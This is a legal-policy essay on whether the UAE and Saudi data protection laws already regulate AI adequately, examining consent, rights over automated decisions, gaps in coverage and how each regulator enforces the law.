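# Whether UAE and Saudi data protection laws already bind AI enough

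## The two laws and the argument that they are enough

Data protection law governs when organisations may collect information about people, what they may use it for, and what those people can demand of them. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia each adopted a general data protection law in September 2021, four days apart. Neither country has a general statute on artificial intelligence, but many AI systems that score, sort or recognise people use personal data, so the two laws already apply to a good deal of AI. Some lawyers and officials consider the existing rules adequate, while others want legislation specifically on AI.

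### Whom the laws bind

The UAE law, Federal Decree-Law 45 of 2021, dates from 20 September 2021 and took effect on 2 January 2022, but the Executive Regulations meant to complete it had still not been issued by mid-2026. The Saudi law, Royal Decree M/19, dates from 16 September 2021 but took effect only on 14 September 2023. Companies then had another year to comply, so the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) could enforce the law in full from 14 September 2024. SDAIA is also responsible for promoting AI in the Kingdom.

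Both laws apply to personal data. In the UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021), the term covers any data about a specific person, or about someone whom others could identify by linking data. A voice, an image, an electronic identifier or a location can be enough. The definition in the Saudi government's *Personal Data Protection Law* is about as wide, and it extends to the dead where the data would identify them or a member of their family. These definitions cover most of the data that a face recognition system, a credit-scoring model or a chatbot with user accounts handles. They do not cover a model that forecasts electricity demand from weather readings, or records anonymised so thoroughly that nobody can trace them to a person.

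The main duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data, even if someone else built the AI system. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. Suppose a bank in Riyadh rents a credit-scoring model from a software company and sends it applicants' records. The bank is the controller and the software company is the processor. If the company instead sells the model outright and the bank runs it on its own machines, the company never handles the applicants' data, so it is neither controller nor processor for that use. It may still be a controller for personal data it used to train the model.

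Both laws can apply to a company that has no office in the country. The UAE law covers controllers and processors abroad that process the data of people inside the country, and the Saudi law covers any party abroad that processes the data of residents of the Kingdom. An American chatbot provider with users in Sharjah and Jeddah therefore has duties under both. Both laws also have exclusions. Those in the UAE law are much broader and exempt government bodies, among others, entirely.

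### Consent and the alternatives to it

In both countries, a controller needs a person's consent to process their personal data unless an exception applies. People can withdraw consent at any time. Under the Saudi law, a controller also may not make consent a condition of a service unless the service directly depends on the processing.

The exceptions to the consent rule matter more for AI than the rule itself, because few companies that train or run models want to ask every person in the data for permission. Article 4 of the UAE law lists ten exceptions and allows the Executive Regulations to add more. For example, a company does not need consent if it needs the data to perform a contract with the person, if the person has made the data public, or if the processing is necessary for the public interest. Article 6 of the Saudi law lists only four exceptions, but one is probably the most useful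 to a business. It allows processing necessary for the controller's own "legitimate interest", provided that the processing respects the person's rights and interests and involves no sensitive data, such as health records or religious belief.

The UAE law is less permissive than the Saudi law on this point because it has no legitimate-interest basis for processing personal data. A retailer in Jeddah that wants to train a recommendation model on its customers' past purchases can argue that it has a legitimate interest in doing so, while one in Sharjah has to obtain consent or rely on the contract exception, which fits model training poorly.

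Both laws also generally limit a controller to using data for the purpose it was collected for, and to the data it needs for that purpose. This can be difficult for AI developers, who often discover a use for old records years after collecting them. The UAE law allows a new purpose if it is "similar or close" to the first. The Saudi law allows one on several grounds, including legitimate interest and the data being publicly available.

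### Why Saudi Arabia rewrote its law before it took effect

Saudi Arabia published its law on 24 September 2021 and expected it to take effect on 23 March 2022. Instead, the law was effectively suspended, opened to public consultation in late 2022, and amended by Royal Decree M/148 on 27 March 2023, according to O'Connell's *An overview of Saudi Arabia's amended Personal Data Protection Law*. O'Connell heads the Saudi digital and data practice of the law firm Al Tamimi & Company.

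The transfer of data abroad seems to have caused the most concern. O'Connell calls the original provision cumbersome and reports "significant concern in the market". The first version required the regulator to approve a proposed transfer, and it made breach of the transfer rules a crime, with up to a year in prison, a fine of up to one million riyals (about $270,000), or both. Such rules threaten the daily operations of a company that keeps its customer records on a foreign cloud service. The amended law no longer requires approval or makes a breach of the transfer rules a crime. It still generally requires the destination to protect the data at least as well as Saudi law does, and the regulator assesses whether it does. O'Connell thinks the result could be read as substantially the same provision, somewhat better drafted.

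The amendment also loosened the law by adding the legitimate-interest ground and removing the explicit duty of foreign controllers to appoint a representative in the Kingdom. It removed an online portal where controllers were to register their processing and pay a fee, though SDAIA kept the power to run a national register and charge for services.

The law in force is therefore less strict than the 2021 version, which Saudi Arabia amended before anyone had to comply with it. Those who fear that an AI statute would be rigid can argue that the Kingdom legislated strictly on a technical subject and had to start again. Supporters of a statute can reply that the correction took only eighteen months.

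### Binding rules and soft law

Al Tamimi & Company found in 2026 that the UAE had "no standalone federal AI law". For Saudi Arabia, *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a survey by the law firm CMS, reports neither an AI law nor any formal process to pass one, and HSF Kramer, another law firm, also finds no AI-specific regulation. The Saudi Global AI Hub Law, a draft from April 2025 that has not been passed, contains no rules for AI systems. It concerns "data embassies", which would let foreign entities store data in the Kingdom under their own country's law.

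Both governments have instead produced a large amount of soft law, meaning official principles, guidelines and strategies that carry no penalty of their own. SDAIA's AI ethics principles date from 2022, and it has since added guidelines on generative AI and deepfakes. In July 2026 Saudi Arabia released a National AI Risk Management Framework, a method for scoring risks by probability and impact. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) classes the framework as non-binding. The UAE has its National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031 and *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a short list of commitments to privacy, transparency and human oversight. According to Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, Saudi Arabia increasingly uses soft law to "bridge the gap between legislation and rapid tech evolution".

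A Saudi company that ignores the fairness principle in SDAIA's ethics document faces no fine for doing so. Lexology's *Artificial Intelligence Law Saudi Arabia* describes the document's principles as the key regulatory framework for AI in the Kingdom, but says that they are not legally binding and that its contributors know of no SDAIA power specifically to enforce them. A private company that breaches the data law, by contrast, risks a warning or a fine of up to five million riyals (about $1.35 million), which the authorities may double for a repeat offence. Anyone who suffers damage from the breach can also sue for compensation.

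Soft law still has some force. A regulator may use its own guidelines to interpret a vague legal duty, and CMS allows for this when it describes SDAIA's documents as non-binding "unless linked to other enforceable laws". DGA Group expects the risk framework to influence later regulation. But the claim that these countries already control AI should mean that companies are not free to refuse to comply. Only binding rules have that effect, so the claim depends on the data laws and any other binding rules that apply alongside them.

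### The argument in four premises

The case for leaving the law as it is runs as follows:

1. The data laws reach the AI uses that matter, because those uses involve personal data.
2. Regulators enforce these laws.
3. Where the data laws stop, binding rules for banks, hospitals and other sectors take over, as do the separate data laws of the UAE's two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM).
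4. An AI-specific statute would therefore add cost and rigidity but little protection.

Premises 1 and 3 can compensate for each other, so the less the data laws cover, the more the sector rules must cover. No other premise can compensate for premise 2, because a duty that no regulator enforces, however broad, gives a company little reason to change what it does. Premise 4 depends on the other three and on a judgement about costs. Its failure would not settle what to do, because if one country's problem is enforcement, the remedy may be to enforce its existing law.

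Nobody seems to defend all four premises together. The argument combines partial statements, and some of the people who made them might reject the whole argument.

Among lawyers, Khan and Khan (2025) come nearest to this argument. In their UAE chapter of the Chambers guide *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, they write that the interplay of AI initiatives and general data protection law "creates a robust framework" for the challenges of AI. They thus endorse premise 1, and partly premise 3, because they also point to AI provisions in the free zones' data protection rules. White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker UAE* describes the free zones in much the same way. But Khan and Khan do not argue against an AI statute, and they make the UAE law sound stricter than it is. They write that it requires explicit consent for automated decisions and profiling, but Article 4 allows processing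 without consent on ten grounds.

Al Tamimi more neutrally describes UAE regulation of AI as "embedded" in existing law, including the Cybercrime Law, the Penal Code and the Civil Transactions Law as well as the data protection regimes. The firm is describing where the rules are, not judging whether they are enough, and it lists a comprehensive AI law as a possible next step for the country's new federal AI authority. Lexology is similarly careful about Saudi Arabia, saying that parts of the data law will affect AI systems "where these involve the processing of personal data". Most of the dispute over premise 1 is about how much AI that condition leaves out.

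Premise 2 has support only for Saudi Arabia, which CMS reports is enforcing its data law. Al Tamimi finds uncertainty about how enforcement will work in the UAE.

Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister of state for AI, offers the best support for premise 4. In October 2023 he told a Dubai conference, "You cannot govern AI," and said governments could govern the use cases instead, in remarks published in Dubai Future Foundation's *Forward-thinking governments are best positioned to lead the development of AI applications*. A data protection law does roughly that, since it applies to a use of data whatever the technology. A year later he stressed the need for proactive regulation, according to The National's *AI will get out of hand without boundaries, UAE minister warns* (2024). Abbas (2025), in *Minister cautions against over-regulating AI industry*, quotes him as "pro-regulation in ways that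 are necessary" but wary of overdoing it, and reports that he wants the Emirates to become a hub for AI acceleration and innovation rather than for regulation.

The official statement closest to the claim that existing rules are enough came from Al Olama in a CNBC interview in October 2026, which Al Bayan's *عمر العلماء* (2026) summarised in Arabic. He said the UAE already applies proactive rules that keep the technology from getting out of control and ensure accountability where it is needed, without restricting innovation. But he did not name the rules, and nothing in the newspaper's account links them to the data law. He also argued that the real debate should be about making AI companies answerable. Within a week, Ibrahim's *Omar Al Olama* (2026) reported Al Olama's view that AI must earn trust through risk-based oversight before it gains broader decision-making powers. He objects to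 heavy rules, but it would be a stretch to say he opposes any AI statute at all.

Saudi officials give a different reason for holding back. In *Saudi Arabia awaiting global AI consensus before regulating, minister says*, Hersey (2025) reports that a minister told a UN-organised conference that the Kingdom would wait for global agreement before introducing its own AI legislation. This is a position on timing, and someone who thinks the present law is inadequate could also hold it.

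SDAIA has not plainly said whether a statute is needed. In September 2026 its spokesman, Saeed Al-Shahrani, told reporters that the Kingdom had moved beyond adopting AI to helping develop frameworks for governing it, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *سدايا* (2026). His main example was the ethics principles, which are soft law. He also mentioned legislation as part of SDAIA's work but announced none on AI. The authority's president, Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, had earlier seemed more in favour of law at a summit in Seoul, judging by the headline of Arab News' *SDAIA chief calls for strong legal frameworks to mitigate AI risks*. The consultancy Access Partnership reads SDAIA's current draft policy on responsible AI as complementing the data law without amounting to an AI-specific law.

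On the other side, the columnist Nidal Al Tunaiji, in Al Bayan's *الإمارات تكتب قانون المستقبل* ("The Emirates writes the law of the future", October 2026), asks readers to imagine an algorithm that decides something about their future, then asks who reviews the decision and who answers for it if it is wrong. Al Tunaiji wants flexible AI legislation built on transparency, accountability, data protection, cybersecurity and non-discrimination, with responsibility divided among a system's developers, operators and users. The column does not mention the 2021 law, which gives at least a partial answer to the question about review. Defenders of the existing law will find it harder to meet the demand for divided responsibility, because a developer that sells a model and never handles the buyer's data has no duties under the UAE law for what the buyer does with it.

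## What the laws require when software decides about a person

Al Tunaiji asks who reviews an algorithm's decision. In the UAE, Article 18 of the data law lets a person ask for a human to take part in the review. The Saudi law gives no such right and relies mainly on duties that a company must meet before it uses the software. Premise 1, that the data laws reach the AI uses that matter, should be strongest for decisions that software makes about people.

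### The right to object in the UAE

Article 18 lets people object to any decision that results from automated processing, particularly one that affects them legally or harms them. This expressly includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about a person, such as their health, finances or behaviour. The UAE government's English text defines automated processing to include programs that run with "limited human supervision and intervention" as well as those that run with none, so a company does not avoid Article 18 by having an employee monitor the system.

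Under the article's second clause, a person may not object if they agreed to the automated processing in a contract with the controller, if other UAE legislation requires it, or if they gave prior consent to it.

These exceptions could leave little of the right to object. A company that already asks for consent to process someone's data can add automated decisions to the same form. The consent has to be specific, clear and provable, but the UAE law doesn't forbid a company to turn away people who withhold it, whereas the Saudi law generally does. Someone who later withdraws consent can presumably object to the next decision, though the withdrawal does not make the earlier processing unlawful. The right to object is often most secure for people whose consent the company never sought because it relied on another ground in Article 4.

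People may still be entitled to human review of automated decisions they cannot object to. The fourth clause requires the controller to "include the human element" in reviewing automated decisions at the person's request, and has no exceptions. The second clause only bars people from objecting, and the third forbids the controller to prejudice the person's rights in the excepted cases, which suggests that some rights remain. A company could answer that review is simply how it handles an objection, so a person who cannot object has no basis for requesting one. Oman's data protection law, which Decree publishes in English, does link the two by requiring the human element in reviewing "the objected-to decisions", but it lets people object in all cases, so the link doesn't deny anyone review. The UAE clause has no such link, so the reading that preserves human review seems better.

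The right to a review is still weak. The law does not require the reviewer to have authority to change the result. It also sets no deadline for the review and does not make the company give reasons. Such details would naturally belong in the Executive Regulations, which have not been issued.

A person also has to know that software made the decision. Article 13 entitles people to free information about decisions based on automated processing, but only if they ask. Before processing starts, the controller has to tell them only its purposes, who will receive the data, and the safeguards for processing abroad. The controller can refuse a request on several grounds, including that the answer might weaken its information security. The article gives people no express right to learn how the system reached its decisions.

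Article 21 requires the controller to carry out an impact assessment, a study of the risks to people, before processing their data, whether or not anyone asks for one. The duty covers automated processing that assesses people systematically and comprehensively, with legal or other serious consequences for them. The assessment must at least address whether the processing is necessary, the risks to privacy and confidentiality, and the measures to reduce those risks. It does not have to address unfair treatment, so a hiring model that keeps every record secret but scores women below equally qualified men could pass. The general duty in Article 5 to process data fairly might cover such a model, but the law does not define fairness.

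### The Saudi rules on automated decisions

Article 4 of the Saudi law, in the Saudi government's English text, gives people five rights. They can learn the legal basis and purpose for collecting their data, access the data, obtain a readable copy, have errors corrected, and have the data destroyed once it is no longer needed. SDAIA's guide to the law for controllers and processors (2023), a non-binding Arabic document, adds a sixth, the right to withdraw consent. None of the six lets a person object to an automated decision or have a human review it.

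*The Implementing Regulation of the Personal Data Protection Law*, which SDAIA issued in September 2023, provides what protection there is in Saudi Arabia. It requires an impact assessment when a controller's activities include making decisions based on automated processing. This assessment is broader than the Emirati one because it must consider psychological, social, physical and financial effects on people. Controllers that make automated decisions must also tell people whether any will be solely automated, meaning that the system alone decides. In the Arabic text in Umm al-Qura, the official gazette, this duty applies to controllers that make automated decisions on a large scale or repeatedly. Someone in Jeddah should therefore learn about the software without asking, but someone in Sharjah may have to ask.

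The remaining rule, on consent, can be read in two ways. Article 11 of the regulation requires a person's consent to be explicit where a controller makes solely automated decisions. On a broad reading, a company always needs explicit consent before it lets software alone decide about someone. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard comes close to this reading when it describes explicit consent as the standard required for automated processing. On a narrow reading, the rule only determines what kind of consent is valid when a company relies on consent. A company that relies on an existing agreement with the person, or on its own legitimate interest, would not need consent. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia issues Implementing Regulations to the Personal Data Protection Law* (2023) is closer to the narrow reading, since it introduces the consent rules as applying where an organisation relies on consent. Neither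 firm discusses which reading is correct.

The texts favour the narrow reading. Article 6 of the law lists cases in which processing "shall not be subject to the consent" that Article 5 otherwise requires, and a regulation made under the law could hardly restore that requirement. The regulation's article on legitimate interest excludes sensitive data but not automated decisions. SDAIA's guide supports the narrow reading by analogy. Sensitive data appears in the same list as automated decisions, and the guide explains that consent for it must be explicit where consent is the legal basis. The English version of the regulation also begins Article 11 by stating that the controller "shall obtain" consent in any appropriate form, while the Arabic in Umm al-Qura has "may".

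The broad reading fits the apparent purpose of the rule better. Under the narrow reading, a company can avoid asking for explicit consent by choosing a different legal basis, which leaves the person with no say before the decision and no review after it. A company that relies on legitimate interest must still document an assessment of the effects on people, stay within what they would reasonably expect, and change its plans or find another basis if the assessment shows harm.

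SDAIA has proposed changes to the regulation, but none would settle the point. Al Tamimi & Company's *SDAIA's Draft Amendments Redefining the Landscape of Data Protection Compliance* (2025) lists the main ones, which concern marketing, data protection officers, record keeping, registration and complaints. The list does not include automated decisions or Article 11. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and AI Authority opened consultation on proposed amendments* (2025) records that the consultation closed on 27 May 2025 and lists no adoption since. A September 2025 copy of the gazette's page still has the original wording on explicit consent.

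### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a logistics company in Sharjah uses software to screen job applications. The software scores an accountant's CV below the company's threshold and emails her a rejection without anyone at the company looking at her application.

The company probably did not need her consent to process the CV, because Article 4 of the UAE law allows processing at a person's request in order to conclude a contract. If it never asked for consent, she can object to the rejection. The contract exception is unlikely to stop her because she has no employment contract yet, although a company might try to rely on the terms of its recruitment website. If she ticked a box accepting automated screening, she has lost the right to object but, on the better reading, can still have a person review the decision. The company should also have carried out an impact assessment before using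 the software. But in practice she may assume that a recruiter turned her down, because the company did not have to tell her about the software.

In Jeddah, the same company should have told her in advance if the software alone would decide, at least if it screens applicants regularly. It would also need a legal basis. The Saudi exception for agreements fits poorly because it refers to a previous agreement, which an applicant does not have. That leaves consent or legitimate interest. Baker McKenzie's *Data Processing in the Employment Context* treats consent as valid in Saudi employment on the same terms as elsewhere. Al Tamimi & Company accept that employers can use legitimate interest, but not for sensitive data, so the company would probably need explicit consent if a CV reveals a disability or a religious belief.

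After the rejection, she can ask for a copy of her data, and the company has 30 days to respond, or 60 in difficult cases. The copy should include her score, because SDAIA's guide treats a conclusion about an identifiable person as personal data whether or not it is accurate. The guide gives the example of a pharmacy that infers customers' health from what they buy. The company may withhold information that would harm its trade secrets, which could include how it calculated the score. If the software misread her qualifications, she can have the record corrected, but the company does not have to reconsider her or have anyone read her application. Withdrawing her consent would only stop further processing.

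If a manager approves the software's result without reading it, the UAE's rules on automated processing still apply, because they cover processing with limited human supervision. In Saudi Arabia, the company can argue that the manager made the decision, so it was not solely automated, and neither the explicit-consent rule nor the duty to announce solely automated decisions applies. SDAIA could refuse to count an unread approval as human involvement, but the Implementing Regulation does not define "solely" and gives an applicant little basis for challenging the company's argument. The company must still carry out an impact assessment under the Saudi rules, because that duty applies to decisions "based on" automated processing, without the word "solely".

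If the employer is a ministry, the accountant has no rights under the UAE law, because Article 2(2) excludes government entities that control or process personal data. The law's definition of an establishment does include companies that the federal or a local government wholly owns, so a wholly state-owned airline that screened her CV would apparently be covered. It is less clear whether the law covers a private contractor that runs the software for a ministry. The contractor is not a government entity, but the law also excludes "government data" and does not define the term.

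The Saudi law counts ministries and other public bodies as controllers, and SDAIA's guide uses the Ministry of Education as an example. Public bodies can process data without consent for security purposes or to meet judicial requirements, restrict people's access to it on similar grounds, and reuse data in the public interest. None of these exceptions fits the routine hiring of an accountant very well. A ministry also cannot rely on legitimate interest, which the regulation reserves for other controllers. Unless another law provides for the screening, the ministry would need the accountant's consent, which would have to be explicit if the software decided alone. On paper, a Saudi ministry therefore has less freedom here than a private company. The UAE law does not cover Emirati ministries at all.

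Suppose the accountant applies for a bank loan instead of a job, and the bank decides using a credit score. The UAE law excludes personal health, banking and credit data that has its own legislation. The exclusion covers the data rather than the institution, so Article 18 still applies when a bank screens job applicants. For the loan, she has to look to financial regulation, which Article 2(2) does not require to offer a right to object or a human review.

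Saudi Arabia's data protection law covers credit data and gives it extra protection. Article 24 requires controls to verify that a person has explicitly consented to the collection or disclosure of their credit data, and the regulation also obliges controllers to follow the Saudi Central Bank's requirements. The consent rule depends on the type of data rather than who decides, so it would still apply if a bank employee approved the software's decision without reading it.

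**The firm is in the DIFC.** The DIFC's own data protection law governs the rejection, because the federal UAE law does not apply to companies in free zones that have their own data protection legislation. Companies in free zones without such legislation remain under the federal law. The Saudi law has no similar exclusion for free zones. Its Article 2 excludes only processing for personal or family use.

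### Harm without a decision about anyone

The applicant's legal position has gaps, but her case at least involves personal data. Other uses of AI can do serious harm without any decision about an identified person.

A chatbot might tell a user to combine two medicines that are dangerous together. If the user has an account, their messages are personal data, and those about health are sensitive. The provider needs a lawful basis for processing them and must keep them secure. Both laws also require personal data to be accurate. That duty would apply if the chatbot invented a criminal record for a named accountant, but it does not cover the dangerous advice, because a false statement about two drugs is not data about a person.

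A faulty industrial system can fall outside both data protection laws. A model that controls pumps at a desalination plant may use only pressure and temperature readings. If it fails and injures a worker, neither law covers the failure. The plant's shift records are personal data, but handling them perfectly would not make the pumps safer.

A model that helps with a cyberattack may contribute to an enormous breach of personal data, but the duties then fall mainly on the organization attacked. A Saudi hospital that loses patient records must notify SDAIA within 72 hours if the breach could harm the people concerned, and it may have broken its own duty to secure the data. The model's developer was not the controller of those records, and neither law required the developer to test what the model could do or to withhold it from release.

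Developers have duties for any personal data they train on. The Saudi chapter of Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), written by the law firm GLA & Company, interprets the Saudi law as applying whenever an AI system trains on personal data, is tuned with it or draws inferences from it. A developer that scrapes the web for text therefore needs a legal basis for the personal data it collects. The UAE exception for public data covers only what people made public themselves, such as their public posts, and not what a newspaper wrote about them. Saudi Arabia more broadly allows lawful collection from publicly available sources, but the developer still needs a legal basis for processing the data. SDAIA has since added general rules on using data for new purposes, which took effect on 25 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and AI Authority adopted General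 Rules for Secondary Use* (2025).

These duties protect the people in the training data. They can require a developer to delete records, collect fewer of them or secure them better, but a developer who did all of that could still release a model that gives lethal advice. Most of the duties would also stop applying if the developer properly anonymised the data.

The Saudi impact assessment comes closest to a safety duty. It applies to the processing of personal data with new technologies, which should include most chatbots with user accounts, and it must cover physical and psychological effects. SDAIA could reasonably expect a provider to record the risk that a user in distress receives harmful replies, along with the measures it will take. But the assessment covers only effects on the people whose data is processed, so it leaves out a bystander whom the user later injures. Even for the people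 it covers, the regulation requires the controller to address the causes and repeat the assessment only if it finds harm to their privacy.

Defenders of the existing laws can reply that these cases are unusual and that most everyday harms from AI involve personal data, including unfair hiring, mistaken face recognition, intrusive advertising and leaked conversations. HSF Kramer points out that the Saudi law, though it doesn't mention AI, governs it wherever new technology or automated decisions use personal data. Some of the protections are also strong. People in the UAE can stop profiling for direct marketing, and this right has none of the exceptions that weaken Article 18. Saudi companies may not use sensitive data for marketing, even with consent.

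The reply is largely right about ordinary commercial uses, and an AI statute that ignored these rules would duplicate many of them. It is a weaker defence of premise 1, because a harm can matter even if it is rare, and the rarer cases include those that could injure the most people. The reply also depends on the assumption that a law which applies to the data controls the decision. That is false for the accountant in Jeddah, who can obtain her score and correct her CV but cannot make anyone reconsider the rejection. An accountant in the UAE can ask for reconsideration, unless the employer is a ministry.

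## Whether the laws are enforced

Premise 2, that regulators enforce these laws, has to be assessed separately for each country. If the company in Sharjah ignores the accountant's request for a human review, Article 24 of the UAE law lets her complain to the UAE Data Office. But that office never became fully operational, and the law sets no penalties for it to impose. In Jeddah she would have fewer rights to enforce, but SDAIA handles complaints and its committees fine companies.

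### What the UAE law still lacks

The UAE law sets no fines. Article 26, in the UAE government's English text, leaves the Cabinet to decide which acts count as violations and what administrative penalties they carry. The articles on data breaches and complaints direct the Data Office to impose those penalties, so they depend on the same Cabinet decision. Any fine quoted for breaching the law would have to come from that decision.

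The law also depends on its Executive Regulations. Article 28 gave the Cabinet six months from promulgation to issue them, a period that ended on 20 March 2022. The Cabinet still had not issued them by 15 June 2026, according to *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The regulations are meant to set, among other things, how quickly a company must report a data breach, how much data obliges it to appoint a data protection officer, and how it can contest a penalty. Some duties are clear enough to follow without them, such as writing an impact assessment or having an employee review a rejected application. But there is no deadline for reporting breaches to enforce until the regulations set one.

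The delay is more serious because Article 29 gives companies six months to comply from the date of the Executive Regulations, and the Cabinet may extend this by another six. The law is in force, so the accountant can argue that she already has her rights under it, but a company that has done nothing can argue that its time to comply has not started to run. Even if the Cabinet had issued the regulations on 16 June 2026, companies would have had until 16 December, so none could have missed the deadline by the beginning of that month.

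The delay may be partly due to the Data Office, which barely functioned. Under Articles 26 and 28, the Cabinet acts on a proposal from the office's director general, so the office had to start the work of completing the law.

Even a working office would have had fairly weak powers to investigate. It could demand a company's record of its data processing, but Article 7 seems to require a decision by a judicial authority before a controller must hand over other information. The UAE law also doesn't give people a right to compensation, as Article 40 of the Saudi law does, so the accountant would presumably have to sue under general civil law.

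### The new federal authority

On 14 June 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister, announced the Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data. It absorbs the Data Office, the government's AI Office and the digital government arm of the telecommunications regulator. The minister of state for AI, currently Al Olama, leads the authority, which reports to the Cabinet.

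The authority can propose legislation, set standards for managing data and AI, and promote compliance across federal bodies. The last function does little to help the accountant, who works for a private company. Morgan Lewis found that no supervisory authority had been "unambiguously designated" for the private sector, even though the law directs complaints to the Data Office.

The firm reports that the market expects the new authority to finish the Executive Regulations and begin enforcing the law. It thinks the structure for doing so now exists for the first time, but it leaves open whether work on AI and digital government will crowd out data protection. That worry seems fair, given how many tasks the authority has. On the evidence up to June 2026, premise 2 is false for the federal UAE law, although the financial free zones have their own active regulators.

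### Saudi penalties and committees

Saudi Arabia's data protection law sets out its own penalties. Under Article 35 in the Saudi government's English text, anyone who unlawfully discloses or publishes sensitive data, intending to harm the person it describes or to gain from it, faces up to two years in prison, a fine of up to three million riyals (about $800,000), or both. The Public Prosecution handles these cases and a court decides them. The article would cover an employee who leaked job applicants' medical records out of spite, but not a company whose software rejected those applicants unfairly.

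Article 36 covers other violations, with warnings and fines of up to five million riyals. A committee of at least three people, including a technical specialist and a legal adviser, decides these cases. It considers the type, seriousness and effects of the violation. SDAIA's president, or a delegate, must approve the decision, which the company can then appeal in court.

The fines probably do not apply to ministries. The English text of Article 36 refers to persons with a "special natural or legal capacity", where "special" looks like a mistranslation of the Arabic word for private. Article 39 separately requires public bodies to discipline employees who break the law. A Saudi ministry that unlawfully rejected the accountant would have broken a binding rule, and she could claim compensation for any damage. However, the ministry would decide for itself how to discipline its staff.

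The procedure is fast for private companies. A case commonly starts with a complaint, a breach notification or SDAIA's own supervision, according to the Saudi chapter of Chambers. Clyde & Co's *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law is live* (2026) explains that a company has five days to respond once SDAIA notifies it of an alleged violation. The company cannot read the statement of claim until its representative has uploaded proof of authority to an electronic platform and the proof has been approved. The committee can demand internal records, inspect confidential data, hold hearings and appoint technical experts. It must notify the company within 15 days of issuing a decision, and the company then has 60 days to appeal.

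These powers could work well against a badly run AI system. A committee could ask the company in Jeddah for its impact assessment and have an expert examine the screening software. If the company had not written the assessment before it started using the software, as it should have, five days would be very little time to write one. A company that rented the software may also not know how it calculates a score.

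A committee's power over software that the company is still using is less clear. Article 36 mentions only warnings and fines, but Chambers also lists corrective orders as sanctions, including orders to suspend or restrict processing. Such an order could cost a company more than the fine if automated screening saves it a lot of money.

### What the Saudi committees have decided

In January 2026 SDAIA announced that the committees had issued 48 decisions over the previous year. Alsubaie, in *Saudi Arabia's data protection authority steps up enforcement*, calls them the first substantive wave of rulings under the law.

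Most of the violations were basic. A&O Shearman's *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law* lists collecting or processing data without a legal basis, disclosing it without justification, failing to protect it properly, and sending marketing messages without consent. Alsubaie reports that a notable number of the cases concerned marketing, and that marketing without consent remains widespread in retail, telecommunications and financial services.

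A second batch of decisions, against several entities, followed in June 2026, according to *سدايا تفرض غرامات على مخالفات حماية البيانات الشخصية* (2026) in the Bahraini newspaper Al Bilad. *سدايا تغرّم وتنذر جهات خالفت نظام حماية البيانات الشخصية* (2026), from the Saudi news site Akhbaar24, lists the most prominent violations as direct marketing without consent, failing to report data leaks within 72 hours, and not appointing a data protection officer. The last two suggest that SDAIA now also punishes procedural failures, a category that would include a missing impact assessment.

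None of these violations specifically concerns an automated decision or an AI system, though some of the cases may have involved AI. A retailer that sends unwanted offers may well have used a model to choose the recipients, and a company that trains a model on customers' records without a legal basis commits the first violation on A&O Shearman's list. But A&O Shearman, Clyde & Co and Chambers describe the 48 decisions without naming any company or giving any individual fine. They also do not divide the total between fines and warnings, so the decisions could be heavy penalties or mostly reprimands.

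The lack of names is consistent with Article 38, which allows but does not require a committee to order a company to publish a summary of a final decision at the company's own expense. This secrecy matters for AI in particular because the rules on automated decisions are unclear. Publishing a reasoned decision could settle, for more than the company involved, whether software needs explicit consent before it decides alone, or whether a manager who approves a decision without reading it counts as human involvement. Court rulings offer little guidance either. As of March 2026, Chambers knew of no notable lawsuits under the law, and it notes that Saudi courts publish few judgments.

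Premise 2 is therefore true of Saudi Arabia's data law in general, but nothing in the published record tests it for the rules that matter most to AI. The January announcement came sixteen months after the law became fully enforceable, and a new regulator would naturally begin with violations that are easy to prove. An unwanted text message is itself evidence of the violation, whereas a case about an unfair score requires an expert, a complaint from someone who may never have seen the score, and a rule that the company clearly broke.

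### Auditors and new draft rules

SDAIA is trying to check more companies than its own staff can inspect. Article 33 allows it to license some private bodies to issue accreditation certificates to controllers and processors, and others to audit or inspect how companies process personal data. In July 2026 it asked for public comment on draft standards for the auditors, according to Almowaten's *سدايا تستطلع المرئيات* (2026). The draft would govern who may conduct audits and issue inspection reports under the law, and also covers safeguards for sending data abroad, according to Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Invites Public Feedback on Draft Guidelines for Licensing Personal Data Processing*.

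Auditors could make companies take the impact assessment more seriously, since a company that writes a careless one now may never have to show it to anyone. But an auditor would check compliance with the data law, and would not need to test whether a hiring model picks good accountants or a chatbot gives safe advice. Article 33 also does not say who chooses or pays the auditor, which strongly affects how thorough the audit will be.

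The Implementing Regulation may also change. A second consultation on amending it ran from 6 October to 5 November 2026, after the one in spring 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and AI Authority closes consultation on proposed amendments*. The new draft is meant to clarify procedures and controls, including the provisions on storing personal data, according to *سدايا تطرح تعديلات لائحة حماية البيانات الشخصية* (2026) in the Saudi newspaper Al Watan. The article does not mention automated decisions.

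### A regulator that also promotes AI

SDAIA enforces Saudi Arabia's data law and is also meant to build the country's AI capabilities. It reports directly to the prime minister, issues data regulations, fosters innovation and oversees the National Center for AI, according to Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law*. It also wrote the AI Adoption Framework, a guide to introducing AI in every sector of the economy.

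SDAIA might go easy on AI companies, because its president is also responsible for the success of Saudi AI. The president forms the violation committees, writes their rules and sets their members' pay. Clyde & Co calls the committees independent, and their members do serve fixed terms, but the president must approve their decisions, including any fine on a promising Saudi AI developer.

Appeals to the courts are only a partial safeguard. Under Article 36, anyone a committee has ruled against can appeal, so a company can challenge a fine it considers too high. The article does not give that right to an applicant who thinks the committee was too lenient or whose complaint led to no action. She could still sue the company for compensation, but she would have to prove that the violation had damaged her.

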